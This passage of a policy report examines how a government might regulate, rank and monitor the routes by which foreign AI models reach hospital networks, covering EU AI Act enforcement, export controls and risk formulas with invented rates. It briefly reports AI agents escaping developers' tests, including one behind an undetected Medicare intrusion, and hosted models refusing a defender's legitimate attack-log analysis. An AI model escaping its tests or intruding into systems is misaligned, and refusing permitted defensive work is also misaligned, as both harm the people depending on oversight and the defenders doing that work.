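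### Enforcement since August 2026

Until this summer, the European Commission depended on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access to it.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models itself and require developers to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A developer that ignores an information request or refuses access for testing can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.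 The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, and it is building its own secure test environments (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)).

The first binding information requests went out in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The widely reported figure of 30 companies is therefore mostly a measure of copyright enforcement. (Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on 26 August.)

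A request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can then test the model.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen says that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some from the press, and she thought the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. Developers can't report information they don't have, even when the law requires them to report incidents.

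*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties begin when a model goes on the market, but a developer may never sell the experimental model that causes an incident. The agent in the Medicare case ran on such a model.

For open-weight models, the usefulness of these powers also depends on timing. The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release, so the Commission has to find out about a dangerous model and intervene while the developer still controls it. Moonshot published K3's weights six days before the enforcement powers began. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 fell after that date. Chinese companies were among those that received requests in late August, but the Commission has not named them. If the Commission had ordered Z.ai to recall the model in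 September, Z.ai could have deleted only its own copies.

### A country with less to offer

If the invented country's parliament copied the AI Act word for word, foreign developers would gain little from complying, because the country has only 12 million people and they could stop serving it. The government would also struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no office or bank account there.

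The country's ordinary powers are more useful. It can prosecute residents who attack computer networks, whether or not they use AI. It can require its two GPU clouds to verify customers' identities, keep records and answer the police quickly. It can also set conditions when it buys software. For example, a public hospital's contract could require suppliers to name every AI model in their products, say where each one runs and pass on any incident report from the model's developer.

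Contract terms bind only companies that want the contract. They would bind the firm that sells the nurse's scheduling assistant, but not a foreign laboratory whose agent ended up on the hospital's website during a test. In that case, the country could ask the Commission to share any incident report that mentions it, but the Commission would not have to agree.

Procurement also determines which foreign government can interrupt a service. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes Chinese downloadable models as free of an American off switch but subject to control from Beijing. The risk comes from the services around the models, since downloaded weights keep working whatever the Chinese government does. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) expects Chinese companies to sell such services to keep their users dependent. A hospital that wants the independence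 of a downloaded model would need to be able to run it without the vendor's cloud.

### When the model runs on a suspect's own machine

Most criminal AI use that investigators have documented so far involved hosted models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI gives the example of a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT until OpenAI disrupted it. It wants the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before serious criminals routinely use such models.

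Under the UK's main surveillance law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, investigators can seek account records from the provider if a suspect uses a hosted model, and in serious cases the authorities can get a warrant to intercept messages in transit. If the model runs on the suspect's own computer, there are no messages to intercept. An internet company's records may show that the suspect connected to Hugging Face, but many students and programmers also connect to it, and the government can require companies to keep such records for at most 12 months.

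Investigators then have to get the evidence from the computer itself. They can seize it under a search warrant or, in some cases, get a warrant to break into it remotely, which the Act calls equipment interference. Either way, they must already suspect the right person, and the software may have kept no record of what the suspect asked. If the suspect rents GPUs instead, the cloud company has records of the customer, so GPU cloud companies are natural candidates for the working relationships with police that RUSI recommends.

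None of this helps much against a group abroad, because British police would have to identify the country it operates from and persuade the authorities there to act.

### Where export controls can work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but "only at the right chokepoints", because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. A rule the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025 illustrates this limit. It restricted exports of the weights of the largest models, those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but excluded open-weight models (King & Spalding, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*).

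The rule would have required a developer to get a licence to send its weights to one customer in a restricted country, but not to release them to the whole world. A LessWrong essay on model release policies traces this exemption to a general principle of US export law, which does not control technology that somebody has made public without limits on further sharing. In May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

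The useful chokepoints come before publication. They are the supply of training chips, access to hosted models that a competitor might distil, and the decision to publish. For the strongest open-weight models, only Beijing can control that decision. Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed July reports that China's commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about tighter export controls, perhaps including limits on sending model weights abroad. A formal proposal for new export controls followed. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads this as a sign that Beijing can shut off the outflow, not that it is doing so now.

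The US government has considered sanctions on Chinese developers. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what US firms may supply to them. Listing them could slow development of the next model by making chips and software harder to get, but it would not affect K3.

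Experts also disagree about how well chip controls work. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined them, and that any single control will eventually fail. It recommends several layers of control instead. This shows that chips get past the controls, but imperfect controls can still delay a developer by months. The question has no practical bearing on the invented country, which makes no advanced chips and has no export licence to refuse.

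### Could anyone enforce a ban?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it relies on). Whether anyone could implement a ban depends on what it prohibits. A government can easily stop established companies from using a Chinese model, because they have lawyers and something to lose. It can also order a hub to remove a file. It can make possession a crime, but to enforce that law it would have to find copies on private machines.

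In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes banning only the models that fail a safety assessment. The usual objection is that people around the world can copy published weights within minutes, so only law-abiding people would obey a ban. MacCarthy's reply, the best to this objection, is that governments also outlaw guns and child abuse images without expecting perfect compliance. Most people would look for a banned model on a hub like Hugging Face or run it on a large cloud, and both are subject to US law. He accepts that US law does not easily reach companies and customers abroad, and for them he relies on cooperation with China.

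A ban that covered model hubs and cloud providers would deter many amateurs from using a model as large as K3, because they have no server of their own to run it on. A determined group could still download the model from ModelScope and rent machines in a country without a ban. A ban would achieve much less against a model small enough to run on a laptop.

A US ban could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. A ban would also reduce the digital sovereignty of countries without a developer, because they would lose the only advanced models they can run without foreign permission.

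### The July letter and Amodei's reply

K3's launch and the talk of US restrictions led technology companies to publish an open letter on 24 July 2026. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counted 77 within days, and a later version on Microsoft's site lists more than 200, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's site on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open weights.

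The signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. Their main security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength. Amodei doubts that wide access always favours the defender. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

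Each argument has force for a different kind of harm. An open-weight model may give the local firm that wrote the hypothetical hospital's booking software its best chance of finding the flaws first, though the firm still has to fix them before an attacker with the same model gets in. No comparable use of a model would protect the hospital's patients from a new virus within days.

The letter also argues that openness can improve safety, because outsiders can study a model and repair its faults. An attacker can still keep the unrepaired version. But closed models have faults that outsiders can't see, and the signatories could cite the Medicare case, in which OpenAI itself took 54 days to find the intrusion.

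Amodei argues that banning US companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He proposes tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. MacCarthy thinks the tests would be ineffective without a ban on models that fail them, so Amodei's proposal would probably lead to bans on particular open-weight models, even though he opposes banning all of them. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global and that China's government would have to take part.

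The two sides therefore disagree less than the headlines suggested. The letter opposes "premature restrictions", and Amodei wants restrictions to follow from test results. They differ mainly on who should bear the burden of proof while the tests are still poor. Both sides also have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones.

Other opponents of a ban are more concerned with the harm it could do. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears government control over a tool for speech and information. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* predicts that a ban would weaken innovation and invite retaliation. Both objections are reasons to keep any restriction narrow, but neither shows that a particular dangerous model should be public.

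### Where restricted users go

Gomes argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users will move to unsupervised channels. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The reaction to the June directive also fits his argument. Lawfare reports that Japan's Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that the US contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

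People who get around a restriction are probably mostly ordinary users. An employee who uses a banned chatbot to write a report doesn't endanger a hospital. Advertisements also don't show how many customers moved. A criminal group that runs K3 on its own servers was already hidden before any restriction, so a ban on downloads would not make it harder to detect.

Displacement is a bigger problem with hosted models, because the developer can no longer monitor anyone who switches to a downloaded one. A government that cuts off a hosted service therefore loses information about dangerous users as well as harmless ones. Gomes expects much less displacement if people can use a monitored cloud at a subsidised price, which the invented country could offer to its universities and small firms.

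### Do control points weaken with time?

*The Closing Window* examines whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. It considers a system in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and keep large clusters of chips in monitored data centres. It lists 15 developments that could undermine this system. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places nobody tracks. The other four are reversible, including states' refusal to accept inspections.

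The limit on training weakens as algorithms improve. The paper cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100 times more computing power than an unmonitored cluster can supply. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the cluster will be sufficient after

ln 100 ÷ ln *r*

years. That is 4.2 years at the slow rate and 1.1 years at the fast one. A government that assumed the slow rate could find its limit useless three years early.

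The argument depends on the computing power used in training being a good guide to danger. Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's jump in cyber skill to further training alone, which suggests that computing power is an imperfect guide. If such jumps are typical, limits on large training runs are weaker than the paper's calculations imply, even before algorithms improve.

A second assumption is that dangerous models will run on clusters small enough to escape monitoring. The paper puts the leading open models at around one terabyte, and K3's hardware needs are consistent with that. But the newest models have become harder to run at home. The GPU cloud becomes a weaker control point for any given capability as smaller models acquire it, but it may stay useful for the newest capabilities for years, as long as the best models keep growing.

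The paper also concentrates on control points that governments might lose, but governments can gain them too. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to compel a developer to open its model for testing. The paper also recommends building location trackers into new chips, which would create a new control point.

The paper concedes that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. But this reasoning would support early action in any year, and it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend. It is most convincing for steps that nobody can undo, and publishing a model's weights is the clearest example. If a foreign developer is willing to promise the invented country's government a warning or a test report, the government should therefore try to secure that promise before the developer publishes the weights. The government can improve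 the hospital's defences before or after a release, but if it waits, the hospital will have less time to benefit from them.

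## How are pathways ranked?

The invented country's map has eleven paths from foreign developers to a hospital's network, plus a separate link for AI agents that break out of a developer's tests. The government can't work on all of them at once, so its analysts have to decide which should get money and staff first.

### Six criteria

Analysts can start without numbers by asking six questions about each pathway. How likely is someone to use it within the 18 months under study? How soon could that happen? How many actors would gain the capability, and how bad would the harm be? Who could see the pathway in use, and could the government do anything about it? The table gives invented answers for five pathways.

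| Pathway | Likelihood | Time | Actors enabled | Severity | Visibility | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account on a hosted service | Medium | Possibly open now | Many, but screened | Medium | Good for the developer, poor for the government | Low |
| Published weights on machines abroad | High | Months | Every capable group at once | High | Very poor | Very low |
| Published weights on a domestic GPU cloud | Medium | Months | A few groups | High | Fair | High |
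| Stolen weights | Low | Unknown | One group, or everyone after a leak | High | Very poor | Very low |
| A developer's test agent | Medium | Open now | None needed | Usually low | Poor until the developer reports it | Low |

Some pathways can be ranked without arithmetic because one is at least as dangerous as the other on every criterion. For example, published weights are more likely to be running on machines abroad than on a domestic cloud, more groups could use them there, the harm would be as severe, and nobody would have advance warning. The foreign pathway is therefore more dangerous, however the analysts weigh the criteria. It is harder to compare stolen weights with a hosted account, because theft is unlikely but the harm would be severe, while an account may be available now but has safeguards.

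It is safer to rank pathways in two lists, one by danger (likelihood, time, number of actors and severity) and one by how much the government can achieve (visibility and control). A single grade would mix the two. For example, published model weights on foreign machines belong at the top of the danger list, but the domestic cloud may be the first thing to fix this year.

Poor visibility can also distort the likelihood column. Attacks on a path that nobody can see go unreported, so analysts may mistake a lack of reports for a lack of attacks.

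### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

National security agencies often combine such judgements with a formula. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies it to AI:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

Threat covers the actors who could do harm, their intentions and their abilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the harm that follows. Reducing any one of the three lowers the risk. The report's example is polio, where vaccination greatly reduced the risk without eliminating the virus. A hospital's risk would fall if fewer criminals had a capable model, staff fixed the network's flaws sooner, or the hospital could take bookings on paper during an attack.

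The Federation of American Scientists calls the formula a heuristic, not a literal equation. Problems arise when analysts grade each factor from 1 to 3 and multiply the grades. For example, they might compare an attack on the hospital's public page of waiting times with an attack on its booking system.

| | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-times page | High (3) | High (3) | Low (1) | 9 |
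| Booking system | Medium (2) | Medium (2) | Medium (2) | 8 |

The scores rank the page as a bigger risk than the booking system, but this order can be wrong. Suppose the grades stand for the following quantities. Criminals attack the page ten times a year, succeed 60% of the time and cause $10,000 of damage per success, for an expected loss of $60,000 a year. They attack the booking system five times a year, succeed 40% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success, for an expected loss of $2 million a year, about 33 times as much.

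The grades show only an order, but multiplying them treats them as amounts. If the analysts had numbered the same three grades 0, 1 and 2, the page would score 0 and the booking system 1, which reverses the ranking without any new information about the hospital.

Using real quantities doesn't solve every problem with ranking. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) examined methods built on the formula that US officials used to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. One of its objections was that the formula leaves out correlations between its factors, which can reverse a ranking. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) returned to this objection.

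For example, suppose one hospital has an open flaw in half the weeks of the year, and criminals check for the flaw and attack only in those weeks. If they attack in every such week and always succeed, the hospital suffers a break-in in 50% of weeks. Multiplying the average threat (0.5) by the average vulnerability (0.5) gives only 25%. A second hospital faces an attack in 60% of weeks, and each attack has a 60% chance of success regardless of timing, which gives 36%. The formula ranks the second hospital as more exposed, but the first suffers more break-ins.

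Attackers may also react to the ranking itself. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), by the same two researchers, describes an attacker who knows how the defender has ranked five possible attacks. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attacker therefore chooses the middle one, and the attacks the defender considered most likely never happen. This is a reason to keep a detailed ranking confidential, though a capable group could guess much of it from what the government protects.

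Brown and Cox want analysts to abandon the formula. They argue that nobody has shown it does better than chance, and that organisations competing for US security funding often leave junior staff to invent the numbers. These are good objections to the scores, but weaker objections to using the formula as a checklist. An analyst who asks about all three factors is less likely to spend the whole budget on the threat and forget the hospital's backups.

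### Different actors, different rankings

*Prioritizing Acquisition Pathways in the State Level Concept* (2012), a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, aimed to rank nuclear acquisition paths by a state's capabilities and assumed strategies, to help inspectors decide where to put their resources. An analyst ranking AI pathways needs a similar description of the actor, but AI developers rarely provide one.

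*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) examines how twelve developers describe potential attackers in their published safety policies. Some developers describe none, and others use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. One of the most precise descriptions, from the start-up Magic, is of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have largely published no such descriptions.

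Zhang proposes replacing these labels with six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The middle column below is Zhang's own profile of a small criminal group. The taxonomy has no profile of a novice or a state agency, so the other two columns combine tiers that seem to fit them.

| Attribute | Novice | Small criminal group | State agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Types requests into existing services | Builds tools around models | Alters weights directly |
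| Knowledge of the field | None | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions | Mastery |
| Organisation | One person | A few people with an informal leader | More than 100 people |
| Infrastructure | What anyone can get | Its own dedicated systems | Large permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | A week to a month | A day to a week | More than six months |

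A novice needs a route that requires only an account, so a foreign inference provider that sells access to a model without safeguards ranks first, and a hosted service with safeguards ranks second. Published weights matter to a novice mainly because they make such inference providers possible. Renting servers for a model as large as Kimi K3 would use up the novice's budget in little more than a day, even if the novice knew how to set them up. A novice could not steal a model or develop one independently.

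The ranking is very different for a state agency. An agency can pay for development or attempt a theft, and it may already have a model that passes the hospital test, so one more open-weight release would give it little. A hosted account can still be useful to a state, as when GTG-1002 used Claude for spying, but an agency that loses the account has other options.

A measure aimed at one of these actors may therefore have no effect on another. Customer checks at inference providers could stop most novices but barely hinder a state. Better security at the developer might delay theft by a state, but it wouldn't affect novices, who wouldn't attempt theft anyway.

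Zhang bases the money tiers partly on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 at today's prices. Placing an actor in a tier still takes judgement. For example, Zhang puts the criminal group in the third infrastructure tier, which is for actors that own and control their systems, but describes the group as renting its machines. Another analyst could reasonably have chosen a lower tier.

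The group's short time horizon also affects its ranking. Criminals who want to be paid within a week will use whichever routes are already open. They won't wait for Moonshot's next release, though they may well use it if it comes out during their next campaign.

### Competing routes

None of these rankings shows how much the government would gain by closing a route. A group that can't get the capability one way may get it another way a month later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a preprint by Daniel Commey, has a simple model of this. The actor gets the capability by whichever route delivers it first, so if the waiting times by the separate routes are *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, the actor's waiting time is

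*T* = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ).

Each route has an acquisition rate, the chance per unit of time that this actor obtains the capability by that route. The model assumes that the rates stay constant and that the routes are independent. For a route with rate *r*, the chance that it has still not delivered after time *t* is e^(−*rt*). The actor has nothing only if every route has failed, so the analyst multiplies these chances together. Multiplying them adds the exponents, which means that the rates add up to a total, *R*, and

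P(acquired by *t*) = 1 − e^(−*Rt*).

The average wait is 1/*R*. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a particular route comes first is its share of the total, *r*/*R*.

Few people have an intuition for rates, but an analyst can calculate a rate from a probability, which is more familiar. If experts think a group has a 70% chance of obtaining the capability within a year by one route alone, the yearly rate for that route is −ln(1 − 0.7), or about 1.2.

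Here are invented yearly rates for the criminal group in the invented country's scenario. "Hosted access" means access through an intermediary, such as an unauthorised reseller. The group can't train a frontier model, so "own development" means improving a weaker model until it passes the hospital test.

| Route | Yearly rate (invented) | Chance within a year by this route alone | Chance of coming first |
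|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | 1.2 | 70% | 60% |
| Hosted access through an intermediary | 0.6 | 45% | 30% |
| Theft or leak | 0.1 | 10% | 5% |
| Own development | 0.1 | 10% | 5% |

The total rate is 2.0 a year, so the average wait is half a year. The chance that the group has the capability within six months is 1 − e^(−2.0 × 0.5), or 63%. The analysts can now remove routes from the calculation and see what changes.

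| Routes closed | Total rate | Average wait | Chance within 6 months | Chance within 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 6 months | 63% | 95% |
| Theft or leak | 1.9 | 6.3 months | 61% | 94% |
| Hosted access | 1.4 | 8.6 months | 50% | 88% |
| Open-weight release | 0.8 | 15 months | 33% | 70% |
| Hosted access and open-weight release | 0.2 | 5 years | 10% | 26% |

Closing the open-weight release route would help more than closing any other single route. It would be the first to provide the capability 60% of the time, but closing it would only cut the six-month probability by about half, because the group would often get the capability another way. Over 18 months, the group would still probably succeed. Closing this route would therefore mainly delay the group, and the government would have to use that time to improve the hospital's defences.

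Closing both main routes lowers the six-month probability by 54 percentage points, more than the 43-point sum of their separate effects. Closing one route has more effect when the other is also closed, because the group has fewer alternatives left. Ranking each route separately would therefore understate the benefit of closing both.

### Whom does a restriction delay?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses the model to compare attackers with defenders. When a developer withholds an AI system's weights, both groups look for substitutes. If capable adversaries find substitutes at a faster rate than defenders do, they also spend more total time with the capability, when earlier access counts for more. By that measure, the restriction then delays defenders more than the adversaries it was meant to stop.

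The same formula gives the effect of a release. An actor with rate *R* has probability e^(−*Rt*) of still lacking a substitute at time *t*, and publication reduces that probability to zero. Suppose the rate without open-weight release is 0.8 for the criminal group, as in the table, and 0.3 for the hospital's small software supplier. After a year of restriction, the group has a 55% chance of having a substitute and the supplier has a 26% chance. Publication would raise both to 100%, adding 45 percentage points for the group and 74 for the supplier.

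Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion is an example of restrictions slowing a defender. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with frontier models on commercial hosted services, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. One incident can't show how often this happens, and nobody ran the hosted and local models on matched cases.

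The result doesn't by itself favour release. A resident with a grudge might have a yearly rate of finding a substitute of only 0.05. After a year of restriction, this person would have a 5% chance of having one, so publication would add 95 percentage points to their chance of access, more than it adds for the criminals or the supplier. If the country has thousands of such people, they could do more harm than the supplier can prevent.

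The capability may also be more useful to one side. In one of the paper's examples, capable adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, so after a year publication still adds slightly more usable capability for adversaries (0.68 against 0.61). The supplier also has to find a flaw, write a fix and get hospitals to install it before anyone is safer. The paper counts the fact that publication can't be undone as a separate drawback.

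In a simplified version of the model, there can be a rate of adversary substitution above which release does more good than control. If misuse by ordinary people or the permanent losses are bad enough, control is better at any rate of substitution.

Giving defenders early access sounds like a way out, but they have to finish their work before the adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders complete their protection at a yearly rate *m*, adversaries find substitutes at rate *R* and the head start lasts for time *w*, the chance of success is

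*m*/(*m* + *R*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *R*)*w*)).

With the paper's illustrative rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries, a one-year head start would succeed about 70% of the time. A two-week head start, the length of Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3, would succeed about 9% of the time. The length of the head start matters less if the defenders are slow. With rates of 0.5 for defenders and 4 for adversaries, even an unlimited head start would succeed only about 11% of the time.

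### Where the model breaks

Adding the rates works only if the routes are independent, but some depend on the same event. Suppose half of the group's rate for hosted access comes from foreign providers that will load the same open-weight model as soon as it appears. If the developer doesn't publish it, the hosted-access rate also falls by 0.3, the total falls to 0.5, and the six-month probability is 22% instead of 33%.

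Closing one route can also increase the use of another. If the group then looks harder for a reseller, and the rate for hosted access doubles to 1.2, the total is 1.4 and the probability is 50%. The benefit of closing the open-weight route then looks much smaller.

Different groups also gain capabilities from shared causes. If ten groups search independently, each with a rate of 2.0, the chance that at least one has the capability within a month is 81%, compared with 15% for a single group. But a published model reaches all ten on the same day, so treating them as independent overstates the chance of an early first attack and understates the chance of a sudden wave of attacks.

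The model also simplifies by assuming constant rates, so a group that has waited a year is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. Open-weight models have been following closed ones by several months, so the chance of a release is low just after a new capability appears and rises later. Suppose the open-weight rate is zero for three months and 2.4 for the next three, while the other rates stay the same. The six-month probability is still 63%, but the three-month probability falls from 39% to 18%. A government using the constant rates would underestimate how much time it had. Some releases are also scheduled rather than random. Once Moonshot had promised K3's weights by 27 July, that date was more useful than an estimated rate.

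The model also assumes that an actor either has an adequate substitute or doesn't. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* acknowledges that an AI model may be an adequate substitute for finding flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided. K3, which succeeded one time in ten on the simulated network, is a borderline case.

The calculation also leaves out the time a group needs to put a model to use. If that takes a month, the group must obtain the model within five months to be ready in six, and the probability falls from 63% to 57%. Two routes with the same rate should rank differently if the developer can cut off only one of them, as it can with hosted access.

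### Ranges instead of single numbers

These rankings depend on estimates of how long each pathway would take. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed methods of acquisition path analysis and historical evidence from nuclear safeguards, and found that estimates of how long a state would need to complete a path can be very uncertain and open to bias, which could make inspections less effective. AI analysts have only a few years of model releases to draw on, while nuclear analysts had decades of experience with reactors and enrichment plants. Nobody has measured how long criminals need to get hold of a capable model.

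A good track record can also mislead. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a US system for predicting political crises, in which crude models came close to the accuracy targets by relying largely on past events. A forecasting model that only repeats the past misses every new conflict. Similarly, an analyst who predicted every month that nobody would publish a dangerous AI model would be right most months but would fail to predict the release of one.

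Analysts can give each rate a range and test how much the result changes. The table below shows the effect of changing one invented rate at a time while keeping the others at their original values.

| Route | Range of yearly rates (invented) | Resulting chance within 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | 0.6 to 2.4 | 50% to 80% |
| Hosted access through an intermediary | 0.4 to 1.2 | 59% to 73% |
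| Theft or leak | 0.02 to 0.3 | 62% to 67% |
| Own development | 0.01 to 0.2 | 62% to 65% |

The probability is 40% with every rate at the bottom of its range and 87% with every rate at the top. The original figure of 63% was therefore far too precise to publish without this range.

The ranking survives better than the probability does. Open-weight release and hosted access both stay ahead of theft and own development throughout. Their order relative to each other isn't settled, because the bottom of the open-weight range is below the top of the hosted range. The analysts should put those two routes in an upper group and the other two in a lower group, instead of numbering them from one to four. (These groups reflect likelihood only. A leak of an unreleased model could be the worst event on the list.)

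The table also helps the analysts decide what to research next. Better information about open-weight releases could move the six-month probability by 30 points, compared with about three for information about the group's own development. Brown and Cox add that information has no value if it can't change a decision. If the government would strengthen the hospital whether the probability was 40% or 87%, it can start without waiting for more research.

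*Who Does Withholding Delay?* tests its conclusions by calculating which of four release policies does the most good under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came first in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimally restricted weights in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access came first in only 8% of cases with narrower ranges of assumptions and in 32% with wider ones. The assumed benefits of openness and risks of controlled systems mattered at least as much as how quickly adversaries acquire capabilities, so testing only that speed would have missed much of the uncertainty.

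Even with ranges, the government still has to choose what to defend against. Brown and Cox describe an attacker choosing between two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack by that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000 for either plan. The attacker may be able to find out in advance whether a plan will work, and the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, so B isn't necessarily the better plan to defend against, even though its chance of success is higher. These are the expected deaths under their assumptions.

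| What the attacker can find out in advance | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work (choosing A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, which here is the light defence against both. This cautious rule leads to avoidable deaths if the attacker turns out to know nothing. It suits the invented country because criminals with a capable model could test several routes cheaply before choosing one. The government should therefore put some of its money into the hospital's network, where every path ends, rather than spending it all on customer checks at the domestic GPU clouds.

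## How are pathways monitored?

The invented country's analysts based their ranking on what they knew at the time, and a single new model could change it. To keep the ranking current, they turn the map into a watch list of indicators, which are observable events or measurements that show a pathway opening, closing or speeding up.

A leading indicator appears before the pathway opens, so it gives people time to prepare but may turn out to be wrong. A confirming indicator shows that the pathway has opened. For example, Moonshot's promise to publish Kimi K3's weights was a leading indicator. The files appeared on Hugging Face eleven days later, confirming that anyone could download the model, but only a test could confirm that it had the hazardous capability.

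### A watch list for the invented country

Each entry needs a source, an interval between checks and an action that officials have agreed in advance. The entries below are suggestions, and there is no sign that any government has tried such a list.

| Pathway | Leading indicator | Confirming indicator | Source | Check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | A developer reports a model that passes the hospital test, or nearly does | Testers get past the public version's safeguards, or the developer reports an attack through an account | System cards, institutes' results, misuse reports | Weekly | Warn hospitals; ask the developer for its test results |
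| Open weights | A developer gives a date for publishing a strong model | A tester finds that the published model passes | Launch posts, hub pages, institutes' results | Daily | Start the hospitals' emergency plan; alert the two GPU clouds |
| Unauthorised copying: theft or leak | A developer reports a break-in | The weights appear in public, or the developer confirms the theft | Security news, foreign agencies | Weekly | Ask foreign agencies who has the model; if it is public, act as for open weights |
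| Unauthorised copying: distillation | A developer reports a campaign aimed at its model's cyber skills | The accused company's next model passes | Misuse reports, institutes' results | Monthly | Bring forward that company's expected date; test its next model first |
| Criminal attack from abroad | Hospitals elsewhere report break-ins that AI carried out | Logs at home show the same methods | Cybersecurity agencies, hospitals | Daily | Take exposed systems offline; share the traces |
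| A developer's test agent | A developer reports an escape from a test anywhere | A notice or a log identifies a system in the country | Developers' notices, press | Daily | Close the flaw; ask the developer for its records; search other public sites |

The distillation row doesn't require proof of copying, because a new model that passes the hospital test poses the same danger to the hospital however the company trained it.

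The interval between checks has to fit the notice a pathway usually gives. Moonshot announced its release eleven days before the weights came out. Analysts who checked every 30 days would have had an 11 in 30 chance of seeing the announcement before the release. Weekly checks would always have caught it, but might have left only four days to act.

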